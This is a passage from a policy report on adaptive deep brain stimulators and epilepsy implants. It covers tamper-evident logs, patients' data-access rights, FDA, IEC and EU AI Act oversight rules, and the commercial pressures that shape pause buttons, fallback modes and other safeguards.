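Here *E* is the entry and *H* is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. If someone later changes Friday's reading from 21.6 to 31.6, the code for that entry and the codes after it no longer match.

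Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the codes after making the change. The patient or an independent body should therefore receive the latest code at regular intervals, for example with each upload, so that a rewritten log would not match the code they already hold. If each entry also includes a secret random value, an outside body could store the codes without learning anything about the patient's brain activity or other health data.

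The device should correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. Even then, the codes only protect what the device originally wrote, so if a movement artefact produced a false beta reading, the log will preserve that reading.

### Legal rights to the data

The privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, gives patients the right to see and copy records that a healthcare provider or insurer uses to make decisions about them. The provider or insurer normally has 30 days to respond and can extend this once by another 30. It must supply an electronic copy in the format the patient asks for if it can readily do so.

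Recordings that a neurologist used to adjust an RNS detector should fall within this right. The right less clearly covers raw data that stayed in a manufacturer's database and was never used in anyone's care. It also applies mainly to providers and insurers, so a patient may have no direct claim against a device maker that is neither. FDA guidance from 2017 encourages manufacturers to share device data with patients who ask, but does not require them to.

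The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further in some ways. It covers connected products in general, and its preamble names medical and health devices among them. Users can request the data their product generates and the information needed to interpret it, free of charge and in a machine-readable format. Makers of products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also build in direct access to the data where relevant and technically feasible.

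For Percept patients in Europe, the Act appears to cover data such as beta readings and delivered current. It does not cover conclusions that a company draws through further analysis, so a maker might supply the readings but withhold an AI system's interpretation of them. Companies can also restrict access in some circumstances to protect trade secrets or safety. A hospital that bought the implant might argue that it, not the patient, is the legal user. Even if it won that argument, the patient could still request their personal data under the EU's general data protection law.

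All these rights depend on somebody having kept the data. If an implant overwrites its time-stamped events after two days and nobody uploads them, there may be nothing left to request. Deleting the data protects the patient's privacy but also removes evidence they could use. Sending the log to storage the patient controls would ease this conflict, because they could keep a full record without giving the company one. They would then have to look after it, and a court or insurer might demand to see it.

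### Whether a patient could interpret the log

With a plain summary, patients could answer some questions themselves.

| Question | Could the patient answer it from the log? |
|---|---|
| Was the current at its lower limit this morning? | Yes |
| Did anyone change my settings last week? | Yes |
| Is my threshold now too high? | They could suspect it by comparing days, but would need a clinician to confirm it |
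| Was a high beta reading caused by movement? | Rarely; a specialist would need the raw signal |
| Did the language model change my sentence? | Only if the log also shows the result without the language model |

More data could also mislead users. An RNS patient who saw 500 detections in a day might think each one was a near-seizure. The number would need an explanation and a comparison with that patient's usual range.

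Schopp and colleagues argue that full technical detail often overwhelms clinicians, who prefer explanations they can act on. They also cite research suggesting that patients have a greater need for explanation, because opaque AI can undermine their autonomy and consent. Yet in their design the detailed dashboard is for clinicians, and the patient's device shows the therapy status in plain language. That is a reasonable default for someone who wants to know whether the stimulator is working, but not enough for someone who thinks the stimulator or the clinic has made a mistake.

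Such a patient needs the full file as well as the summary, and probably an expert to read it. The clinic chose the thresholds and the manufacturer built the device, so an expert from either might be assessing their own employer's error. An outside engineer could read the file instead, provided the manufacturer publishes the file format and the rule behind each command. With a learned model, the manufacturer would also have to keep every version that had run on the patient's device and let the engineer test each one.

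## What regulators require of automatic stimulators

Manufacturers decide what a stimulator records and which controls its user gets, and most official advice on these choices is voluntary. The main US text, the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), is guidance. Its "should" statements are recommendations, and a company can take another approach that satisfies the law. The binding requirements are more general. A company needs FDA approval before it can sell a high-risk implant, and it must follow quality rules for designing and testing its products, but those rules do not require a pause button.

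The FDA's guidance covers devices that measure a signal from the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response, such as insulin pumps, ventilators and anaesthesia machines. For implants such as neurostimulators, the FDA states only that "elements" of the guidance may apply, and that long-term use may raise further issues. The guidance followed a 2015 workshop on critical care, where a clinician is usually close by, whereas someone with a brain implant is mostly at home.

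An international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, also covers these controllers, whether they use fixed rules or neural networks. It is published as IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). Its "shall" requirements are mandatory only for companies that claim to comply with the standard. The European version, SIST's *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), likewise describes compliance as "one means of conformity" with the medical device law of the time. The standard probably does not directly cover the implanted part of a stimulator, because the general standard it supplements leaves active implants to a separate ISO series.

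Neither text fits a speech interface, because a decoder that turns brain signals into words does not deliver a treatment to adjust anything in the body.

### Limits on more than the current

The FDA suggests that designers consider limits on the highest and lowest dose, the total dose over time, the rate of change, and how far the result may overshoot its target. The total should include any dose that the body has not yet responded to. This matters in dystonia, where a new setting can take weeks to work. An algorithm that raised the current every day because symptoms had not improved could go well past the right dose before the first increase took effect.

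These are broader than the limits on current and charge density in most stimulators. But the FDA gives no figures for them, and its advice is meant to prevent unsafe treatment. A company could follow it fully without considering how far stimulation may change a person's mood or judgement.

The guidance also asks companies that build a controller from clinical rules to check whether it applies those rules as the original studies did. If a study adjusted a drug once an hour and the device adjusts it every minute, the study may not show that the device is safe. The same question arises when clinicians used to adjust a stimulation dose every few months and an implant now changes it several times a minute.

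The IEC standard requires manufacturers to characterise how the response to treatment varies between patients and within one patient over time. In Parkinson's disease, that would include the drift in beta power that Busch and colleagues saw over several days.

### Fallback modes and alerts

The FDA recommends that devices detect unsafe conditions and have a fallback mode for them. In its example, a sensor comes loose and the device switches to a fixed, predetermined dose. The device then tells the user why it switched, how much treatment it has delivered and how to fix the problem. If the fallback needs a human response, the designer should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls.

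This is close to what a Parkinson's patient would need. Yet the FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive stimulation 17 months after issuing the guidance, and the public summary describes no automatic fallback to a fixed level. The implant may have protections that the summary leaves out, but the guidance did not require Medtronic to include this fallback.

The FDA also recommends an alert when a device approaches its safe operating limits or can no longer control the signal. Its example is a device that has delivered the maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching its target. That alert would have missed the fault in the invented case of the woman with drifting beta readings, because her current was stuck at the minimum and her readings never rose above the upper threshold. To catch it, the implant would also need to raise an alert when the current stays at its minimum or maximum for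 an unusually long time, whatever the reading.

The FDA also warns that automatic control can hide a patient's decline, because a device may keep a signal steady by delivering more and more treatment, so that no alarm sounds. A Parkinson's implant could do this for months as the disease progressed, and the patient would notice only when the stimulation current reached its upper limit or they paused the algorithm. The FDA's remedy is to show users the present and past doses.

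### Teaching users to distrust the device

The FDA's guidance addresses complacency, automation bias and the other hazards of automatic control mostly through clear displays, labelling and training. Users should know which modes the device can enter, how to recognise that it is near its limits and how to leave automatic mode when the treatment seems wrong. The FDA also suggests that trainees experience complacency and failed alerts in practice sessions, so that they learn to question the device.

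In a simple practice session, the clinic might let a patient feel the pause level for half an hour, then ask them to find the pause control without help.

Under the guidance, a manufacturer that relies on the user to notice danger and intervene should also test whether users can do so and show that their intervention adequately controls the risk. A pause button counts as a safeguard under this advice only if people with tremor, slowness or poor memory can use it in time.

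In the guidance, "user" can mean a doctor, nurse, patient or other caregiver, so a company could train the neurologist thoroughly, give the patient a leaflet and still claim to have followed much of the advice on users. The guidance asks companies to identify who will operate the device, but it lets them decide how to divide control.

### What the log has to contain

Under the standard's 2020 amendment, the IEC requires compliant equipment to be able to log at least the following values, shown with their equivalents in a Parkinson's stimulator.

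| Value in the standard | Equivalent in a Parkinson's stimulator |
|---|---|
| Command or reference variable | The beta thresholds |
| Controller output or manipulated variable | The current the algorithm requests, or the current the implant delivers |
| Physiologic or feedback variable | Measured beta power |
| Any other patient variable the controller uses | Posture, for example |

The "or" in the second row would allow a log to record only the current that the algorithm requested, not the current that reached the patient. Such a log would not reveal a fault in the pulse generator. The manufacturer bases the log's detail and duration on the hazards it has identified. The log "should" keep the data for a reasonable period, which the amendment does not define.

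The FDA suggests also recording changes of mode, the number of automatic adjustments, clinicians' interventions and everything users enter, which would let investigators trace the cause of a failure. It asks only that the labelling state who has access to these data. A manual could meet that request by telling patients they have no access, and they would then have to rely on the data-access laws in the US and EU.

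### Changing a learned algorithm after approval

The closed-loop guidance gives little specific advice on machine learning. In it, the FDA asks companies to describe the model and its training data, and to discuss their test plans with the agency. A separate FDA document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers later changes to such models.

In such a plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. If it authorises the plan, the company can make the covered changes without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

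A model trained on 200 patients may work badly for people unlike them, and a company that had to reapply for every correction might leave the fault in place. The plan lets the company make corrections without reapplying each time, and it makes the company commit to its tests before it knows the results.

A plan could give an algorithm more authority only if the FDA agreed to include that change. Suppose a learned controller can vary only the current, between 2.0 and 3.0 mA, with pulses of 60 microseconds. Its plan allows a later version to choose pulses of up to 90 microseconds if that version passes certain tests. With the chronaxie of 65 microseconds used earlier for tremor relief, a 90-microsecond pulse would excite the same nerve fibre with about 17% less current than a 60-microsecond pulse. Stimulation at 3.0 mA could therefore reach additional fibres, even though the clinician's limits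 on current stay the same.

The FDA might reject this plan or demand more evidence. A change of purpose, such as from treating movement to treating mood, should fall outside any plan, because plans are meant to keep a device within its intended use. But a company can give an algorithm more control without changing that use. In the example, the device still treats Parkinson's disease, but the algorithm now controls two settings instead of one.

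No step in this process requires the patient's consent. The US statute behind these plans lets the FDA require labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. The agency judges whether the changed device is safe and effective, not whether a particular patient wants the change. So a plan could, in principle, give an algorithm more control over someone who received the implant years earlier and never heard of the plan.

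If a clinician has to switch on an update's new function, the ordinary medical duty to explain a change of treatment gives the patient a chance to refuse. An automatic update might not involve a clinician. The FDA could preserve the patient's chance to refuse by authorising these update plans only if any new function stays off until the patient agrees to it.

### Who holds the stop button in the EU

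Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, and override or reverse its output. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

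Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets the designer of a brain stimulator decide what counts as a "safe state". It could mean a pause for a Parkinson's patient and no stimulation for someone with an epilepsy implant.

Whoever is assigned oversight has the power to interrupt the system. The provider, usually the manufacturer, builds in the controls. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system professionally, then chooses overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For an implant, the deployer would probably be the hospital and the overseer a neurologist or specialist nurse. The hospital could perhaps train a patient for the role, but the patient has no right to it.

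The Act requires oversight to be effective. A neurologist's stop button is little help to a patient whose stimulator malfunctions at home on a Sunday, so the patient could reasonably argue that they need a control of their own. But this argument is still about how to oversee the system well, and the hospital might answer it by providing a telephone line and remote access.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so if someone buys a brain interface and uses it at home, there may be no deployer to assign an overseer. The manufacturer would still have to design the interface for oversight. The buyer would be the obvious person to carry out that oversight, but Article 14 does not assign the buyer this role.

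The EU AI Act probably does not cover today's adaptive stimulators. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and a stimulator that follows a beta threshold set by a clinician fits that description. An implant that used a learned model would probably count as high-risk, because EU law already requires an outside body to assess implanted stimulators.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, including this duty. The rules will now apply to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. Someone who receives an implant in early 2028 and keeps it for ten years might therefore never benefit from Article 14.

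### UNESCO and the right to withdraw

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It gives governments non-binding guidance, so a patient cannot enforce it against a manufacturer. It protects users largely by calling for free and informed consent, which they can withdraw. Unlike Article 14, which focuses on the organisation using the system, the Recommendation focuses on the person whose brain is involved.

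A patient who withdraws consent to adaptive stimulation may still have no way to stop it. If they tell the clinic on Monday that they no longer want it, but the clinic can't see them until Thursday and the handset has no pause control, the algorithm keeps running for three more days.

Withdrawal of consent also has to be specific to be useful in a closed-loop device. A user may object to automatic adjustment but want to keep the stimulation, or accept the current algorithm but refuse its next version. Governments that turn the Recommendation into law would need to decide whether consent to the algorithm is separate from consent to the implant.

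### The pause that no rule guarantees

The table compares what the texts offer for each safeguard, and who gets to use it.

| Safeguard | FDA guidance and IEC standard | Article 14 of the AI Act | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override or stop | FDA: train users to leave automatic mode | Power to override, reverse or halt | The trained user or assigned overseer, often a clinician |
| Pause with treatment continuing | FDA: a fixed dose is an example of a fallback after a fault | A possible "safe state" | Nobody in particular |
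| Limits on stimulation | FDA: consider limits on dose, total and rate of change | No specific limit | Manufacturer and clinician |
| Fallback mode | FDA: recommended, with notice to the user | Halt in a safe state | The device, or the overseer |
| On-device processing | FDA: plan for lost communication and cyberattacks | Not covered | Manufacturer |
| Logs | IEC: required for compliance; FDA: say who has access | Covered by Article 12 instead | Usually manufacturer and clinic |
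| Withdrawal of consent | Not covered | Not covered | The patient, under UNESCO's non-binding Recommendation |

The clearest gap in these texts is that none gives patients an enforceable right to suspend the algorithm while continuing treatment. Percept patients can do so because Medtronic built a control for it and the FDA counted that control among the measures that reduce risk. Another company could propose a different set of measures without this control.

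A rule to fill the gap would need exceptions. An epilepsy implant may have no fixed dose to fall back on, and a clinician may have good reason to restrict the pause for a patient who becomes manic. The rule could require a patient-operated pause wherever a tested fixed dose exists, and require any clinic that disables it to give a written reason that the patient can challenge.

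## Clinical and commercial pressure to hand control to algorithms

Medtronic's Percept implants contained an adaptive algorithm for years before doctors in most countries could use it. According to the FDA summary, the company built the feature into the firmware and disabled it. The FDA approved the Percept PC in June 2020 and the rechargeable Percept RC in January 2024 without assessing the adaptive feature, because Medtronic had left it out of both applications.

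The feature became available at different times in different places. The first three rows of the table come from the FDA summary. Medtronic announced the Indian launch and the Canadian licence in separate 2026 releases.

| Region | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | May 2020 and November 2022 | Medtronic began selling the feature, first with Percept PC and later with Percept RC |
| Europe | January 2025 | Medtronic began selling it with both models |
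| United States | 20 February 2025 | The FDA approved it |
| India | 27 April 2026 | Medtronic announced its launch |
| Canada | 27 May 2026 | Medtronic announced that it had a licence |

An American who received a Percept PC in July 2020 therefore carried the algorithm for about four and a half years before a doctor could switch it on. When the US approval came, more than 40,000 people worldwide had Percept devices, according to Medtronic (2025). Some of them could not use the feature because the approval covers only Parkinson's disease and their implants treat epilepsy or another condition.

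Uptake has been slow by comparison. Medtronic (2025) reported in October 2025 that more than 1,000 patients had received adaptive stimulation, and by March 2026 the company put the number at about 2,000. Both figures include everyone who has ever received it, so they may include patients who, like Benjamin Stecher, went back to continuous stimulation.

### What a clinician still had to do

Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic’s adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson’s disease* describes activation as essentially a wireless software update, which is fair for the delivery but leaves out most of the work. The clinician needed version 5.0 of Medtronic's tablet app, which could also load the latest approved firmware into older Percept PC implants. The clinician then looked for a usable brain signal, and 12 of the 85 people in the ADAPT-PD trial failed that first screening. If there was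 a signal, the clinician set the thresholds, amplitude limits and pause level.

Patients' stimulation therefore did not become adaptive overnight, and the appointment gave them a chance to refuse. The preprint *Chronic Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease* describes one centre that offered a trial of the dual-threshold mode to the first 20 eligible patients who came for a scheduled visit between January and April 2025.

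The patient's app needed no update because Medtronic had already built in the adaptive screens, including the pause, and disabled them. They appear when the app connects to an implant in which a clinician has enabled the adaptive feature, so enabling the algorithm also gives the patient the means to refuse it.

### Safeguards that exist only as settings

Software that can reveal a pause button can also hide it, and the same is true of an amplitude limit, alert or fallback mode that exists only in code. Nothing suggests that Medtronic plans to remove any of these, but such safeguards last only as long as whoever controls the software chooses to keep them or a regulator requires them.

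Dormant features also benefited existing patients by sparing them another operation. Activating such features could add new protections, such as an alert when the current is stuck at its lower limit.

The patient has little influence over which kind of update arrives. Medtronic writes the software, the FDA decides whether the company may release it, and the clinician decides whether to enable a new function. A US patient who had surgery in 2020 agreed to an implant that the FDA had then approved only for continuous stimulation. Their next real chance to decide came when a clinician proposed the new mode.

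Some updates change a device without adding a mode that a clinician would need to propose. The FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE)* (2025) record for Medtronic's dystonia system lists one that the agency approved on 8 December 2025. It changed how the clinician's app loads event logs, revised the user interface and fixed bugs. The FDA took 70 days to decide, so even modest changes go through review. The entry does not specify the interface revisions, which were probably routine. But several of the user's safeguards are in the logs and screens, and a patient would have no obvious way to learn that either had changed.

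### Why clinics want automation

To program continuous stimulation, a clinician typically tests one electrode contact at a time, raising the current until symptoms improve and side effects appear. This can take several long visits, and the settings may suit the patient only during those visits. In an article from the Cleveland Clinic, a clinician calls the choice of continuous settings "a best guess". In its sales brochure *Percept™ family with adaptive BrainSense™ technology*, Medtronic points out that doctors typically spend only a few hours a year with each patient. The company is using this shortage of time to sell automation, but its claim is plausible.

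Demand for the time of deep brain stimulation (DBS) specialists is likely to grow. The Michael J. Fox Foundation and Medtronic (2026) estimate that 6 million people have Parkinson's disease and expect the number to double by 2040. The baseline is uncertain, since Medtronic's Canadian release puts the current number at more than 10 million. DBS suits only some of these people, but clinics would still struggle to train specialists as fast as the number of patients grows.

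Adaptive stimulation does not relieve this shortage at first. Setting up both modes in ADAPT-PD took an average of 4.1 visits, and the Berlin team needed 7.8 for a single mode. *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson's disease* reports that one participant in the Lausanne walking study had earlier needed six clinic sessions over three months for beta-based stimulation.

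A hypothetical clinic wants to offer the feature to 100 patients. Each visit takes an hour, and the clinic's one specialist has 15 hours a week for programming, 45 weeks a year.

| Visits per patient | Total hours | Share of the specialist's 675 programming hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (ADAPT-PD average) | 410 | 61% |
| 7.8 (Berlin average) | 780 | 116% |

At the Berlin rate, the specialist would not finish with these patients in a year, even seeing nobody else. The number of visits would probably fall with experience, since the Berlin team was working out its method as it went.

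The 2026 review *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* describes clinicians doing less repeated manual adjustment and more supervision, checking that the signal is still valid and that the thresholds still fit the patient. The review suggests that this may eventually save time if the signal is stable, but notes that no large trial has compared the time or cost of adaptive and conventional stimulation.

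A clinic in this position can treat fewer patients, shorten visits or use software for part of the job. Software is the most attractive option, but it would take over a different kind of control. At present, a clinician sets the limits and thresholds within which the algorithm chooses the current. Software that relieved the clinician would have to help set them too. This is an inference from the workload, but the review lists automated tuning among the field's research aims and AI-driven control among its longer-term goals.

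Patients add to the pressure. Most of those evaluated in ADAPT-PD preferred adaptive stimulation to their old settings. According to the review, about 45% of the trial's patients preferred it even though their diaries showed fewer hours of good "on" time than before. The review suggests that they may have valued steadier symptoms or a greater sense of confidence or control. Because the comparison was unblinded, expectation could also explain the preference. But if the review is right, some people feel more in control when they have fewer adjustments to make, and a designer who added more buttons to help them would misjudge what they want.

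### Software that suggests the settings

The US approval of adaptive stimulation also covered the BrainSense Electrode Identifier, which uses the patient's brain signals to suggest which contacts to try first. Medtronic's announcement describes it as a "real-time snapshot" of those signals and does not mention a learned model. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ technology* page presents the suggested contacts as a starting point for programming.

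Medtronic claims that initial programming with this tool is 85% faster than traditional electrode selection. The claim is based on a 2024 conference abstract and is ambiguous. If the traditional method takes an hour, "85% faster" could mean nine minutes (85% less time) or about 32 minutes (85% more speed). The claim also covers only the first choice of contact. The clinician still has to set the thresholds and amplitude limits, which caused much of the trouble in Berlin.

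NeuroPace's ECoG Assistant plays a comparable role for epilepsy. The Bayesian searches described earlier went further, since the computer chose the settings itself.

Both commercial tools only advise, but a busy clinician may accept their advice without checking it. Suppose a future version of a programming app proposes amplitude limits from a patient's recordings. Testing them properly, with and without medication, takes 40 minutes. The clinician has six people waiting, sees a proposed range of 2.0 to 3.4 mA and taps "accept". The record now shows limits entered under the clinician's login, and the patient can't tell that nobody tested them.

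The tool might still be right more often than a hurried clinician. A fair test would compare its limits with carefully tested ones and count how often patients had side effects or too little relief under each. Until then, the software could at least record whether the clinician tested the proposed range, changed it or accepted it as is.

Remote programming eases the shortage and need not give an algorithm more authority. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians could make some adjustments at remote visits. A clinician on a video call can still ask how the patient feels before changing anything, and this is the safeguard to preserve. Once the remote connection exists, though, a company could also use it to let software adjust the settings between calls.

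### What companies stand to gain

Competition favours automation because the basic treatment is well established. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) names Medtronic, Boston Scientific and Abbott as the three dominant makers of deep brain stimulation (DBS) implants. It lists the current Boston Scientific and Abbott systems as unable to sense the brain signals that Medtronic's Percept uses. Newer companies, including Newronika with AlphaDBS and Amber Therapeutics with Picostim, are trying to enter the market by adding sensing and adaptive stimulation. Employees of Boston Scientific and the device company CorTec co-wrote the paper.

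Medtronic has marketed itself as the only provider of adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS). When the FDA approved the feature, an executive said no other company in the world offered an adaptive DBS system. MedTech Dive reports that sales in Medtronic's brain modulation business had just grown by a "mid-teens" percentage, driven by Percept, and that chief executive Geoff Martha expected the adaptive launch to keep the business growing faster than the market.

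These statements show that the company expects to profit from automation, but not that it has weakened a safeguard to do so. Commercial pressure is more likely to shift engineers' time toward the features that win sales. A hospital choosing between implants can easily compare which ones adapt automatically, but few buyers are likely to ask how old the average pause level is or whether patients can read the log.

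People with an implant cannot switch manufacturers without surgery, but most will eventually need a new pulse generator. Lampert and colleagues note that adapters allow some generators to work with another company's leads, so a patient could switch to a competitor at that point. New software gives the patient and clinic a reason to stay with the original manufacturer. It may also tempt people with older implants to replace them early, and the 2026 review raises the ethical question of elective replacement when the benefit is uncertain.

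The effect of reimbursement is harder to establish. The review found no formal cost-effectiveness analysis of adaptive DBS and no evidence that the devices uniformly cost more than continuous ones, so insurers can't yet tell whether the extra visits pay for themselves. Clinics' incentives probably depend on how insurers pay them. If a clinic receives a fixed sum per patient each year, every extra visit adds to its costs, which makes automated programming valuable. If it is paid per visit, setup brings in money, but the specialist's time is still limited. Under either system, a clinic is unlikely to spend half an hour testing the pause level unless it is paid for that time.

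Collecting data gives companies another reason to keep the algorithm running and the device connected. The Lausanne team needed recordings from forty patients to build its decoders, and a company with thousands of users could collect far more. Medtronic (2026) quotes *Fast Company* magazine praising its investment in "AI, robotics and data-driven platforms". The phrase does not reveal what Medtronic does with brain recordings, but long recordings from people on adaptive stimulation would probably help any manufacturer design its next algorithm. The manufacturer therefore has an interest in having patients upload data that their treatment may not require.

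Some patients want more data collection as well. Stecher argues in Tomorrow Edition that adaptive stimulators should use data from wearable sensors, because beta activity alone may not show what is happening to the person. His proposal might improve the treatment, but it would also give whoever stores the data a detailed record of his movements.

Companies also influence how patients learn about these choices. In November 2026 the Michael J. Fox Foundation, a leading Parkinson's charity, launched educational materials on DBS with Medtronic's support. The foundation keeps editorial oversight, an important protection. A reader could judge how well it works by checking whether the materials explain continuous stimulation, the pause and the reasons people give up adaptive stimulation as clearly as they explain the benefits.

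Liability could push toward or away from algorithmic control, though this is an inference from incentives, not a finding from court cases. A manufacturer may want a clinician to approve every limit, because that puts a professional between its algorithm and the patient. It may also be reluctant to let patients change thresholds in case they hurt themselves. Clinicians may find the software's suggested setting hard to refuse for fear of blame. If the patient is later harmed, a clinician who rejected the suggestion may have to explain why, while one who accepted it can point to the manufacturer.

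### What holds automation back

The FDA has been the clearest check on this pressure so far. The adaptive algorithm stayed disabled in US implants until the agency had reviewed trial data, and the approval describes it as an optional tool for the clinician. The agency also concluded that the trial did not clearly show which kinds of patients benefit, so hospitals have little support from that review for making adaptive stimulation the default for everyone.

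DBS clinicians have also been cautious. The 2026 review recommends waiting at least a month after surgery before starting adaptive stimulation, because the operation can temporarily suppress beta activity. It also recommends continuous stimulation as the default for anyone without a reliable signal, and calls for fallback options and continued patient involvement as algorithms take over more control. Five of its six authors declare research funding or fees from Medtronic, which gave them some reason to favour the technology and makes their caution more convincing.

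The threat of a lawsuit could make a device company more cautious. If a patient fell after the stimulation current had spent weeks at its lower limit, the patient's lawyers would ask who set the limit, whether anyone tested it and why no alert sounded. A company that expected these questions might add an alert and keep better logs, but it might also record less so that it had less to disclose. Rules on what a device must log therefore matter more than the threat of a lawsuit alone.

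Patients can give up adaptive stimulation if they cannot adjust it, as Stecher did. He warns manufacturers that users will manually override an implant that relies on one flawed signal. Losing users this way puts less market pressure on an implant manufacturer than it would on a phone or watch maker, because Stecher still has his implant and the manufacturer has already been paid for it. The manufacturer's reputation suffers, and it perhaps loses a later sale.

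He writes that a technology needing "manual tweaking by highly specialized neurologists isn't scalable", and proposes letting patients adjust part of the algorithm's range. A company could equally conclude from the same complaint that software should replace the neurologist and adjust the range itself. That would be easier to sell to a clinic short of staff, since patients who adjust their own settings may need teaching and support, but it would give patients no more control than before.

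### Which safeguards would last

A safeguard is more likely to survive these pressures if the people who pay for it also benefit, if a rule requires it, or if it is built into hardware that software cannot change. The table applies these tests, and its entries on who pays and who benefits are judgements based on how the devices work, not measured costs.

| Safeguard | Who mainly pays | Who mainly benefits | Does a rule require it? | Could an update remove or weaken it? |
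|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit limits on current | Maker | User and maker | Safety standards address electrical harm | No |
| Clinician-set limits | Clinic, in testing time | User, clinic and maker | Percept's approved design requires the clinician to set them | Yes, by suggesting or widening them |
| Continuous stimulation as an alternative | Almost nobody, since it already exists | User and clinic | No general rule, but adaptive mode is approved as an option | Yes, in principle |
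| Stop | Maker | User | No general right for patients | Yes, if it is a button in an app |
| Pause | Maker builds it; clinic maintains the level | User | No, but the FDA counted it among Percept's safety measures | Yes |
| Fallback after a signal fault | Maker and clinic | User | The FDA recommends it | Yes |
| On-device processing | Maker in design; user in battery life | User and maker | No | Partly, by uploading more data or moving decisions elsewhere |
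| Log the user can read | Maker and clinic | User | Only in part | Yes |

Limits built into the implant's circuits withstand clinical and commercial pressure best, because the manufacturer pays for them once, before sale, and has no commercial reason to want an implant that can burn tissue. But they also do the least to prevent algorithms from taking control, since an algorithm can make every treatment decision without approaching the limits.

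Continuous stimulation is almost as secure. It has decades of evidence behind it, clinicians want it as the default when the signal is poor, and companies still need it for patients whose signals are unusable. It could become less secure if clinics got out of practice at programming it. A specialist who has spent ten years setting up adaptive stimulation, with software choosing the contacts, may be slow to find a good fixed dose for a patient who wants to stop using the algorithm. The FDA warns about this kind of decline in manual skill.

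Clinics, manufacturers and patients all have reasons to want clinician-set limits, so a company is unlikely to abolish them. But setting them well takes time, and pressure to reduce that time could leave the limits in place without the testing needed to choose them. To prevent this, a regulator would have to ask for evidence of testing, since two numbers in a settings menu are little evidence that anyone tested them.

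The pause is vulnerable in a similar way. Medtronic would presumably have to persuade the FDA that Percept was still safe without one of its listed safety measures before removing the pause. That is a substantial obstacle, but it protects only this product. A more immediate danger is that clinics will neglect the pause level, because they get no obvious reward for keeping it up to date. Insurers could change that by paying for the extra minutes it takes to test the level. The stop control needs less upkeep because it has no level to update.

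A fallback mode, like the pause, may depend on a tested fixed dose. One advantage is that manufacturers have their own reasons to handle signal faults well, because failures that harm patients bring complaints, investigations and extra clinic visits. But a manufacturer can choose any response it considers safe, including one that suits most patients and leaves a particular user undertreated. If the fallback is a software setting, an update could change the chosen response for everyone who has the implant.

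Implants that have to react quickly will probably keep processing data on the device, because a treatment that failed whenever a connection dropped would hurt both the patient and the company. The privacy this provides is less likely to last, since better wireless hardware would make recordings easier to upload. Slower decisions, such as where to set a threshold, are the most likely to move to a company's servers, because they don't need an immediate answer and can be improved with other patients' data.

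Manufacturers have less commercial reason to provide the user's log than any of the other safeguards. They would have to publish its format, store the entries and answer questions about them, and the log might be used as evidence against them. Clinics face the same problem on a smaller scale. A company might still offer a log, for example to win the trust of patients who are nervous about automatic stimulation, or to prove that a fault lay elsewhere. Without a requirement, though, companies will probably design the log for engineers and clinicians and give patients a simplified screen. Buyers could change this more quickly than regulators. A large hospital group or national health service could make a readable patient log a condition of buying the implant.
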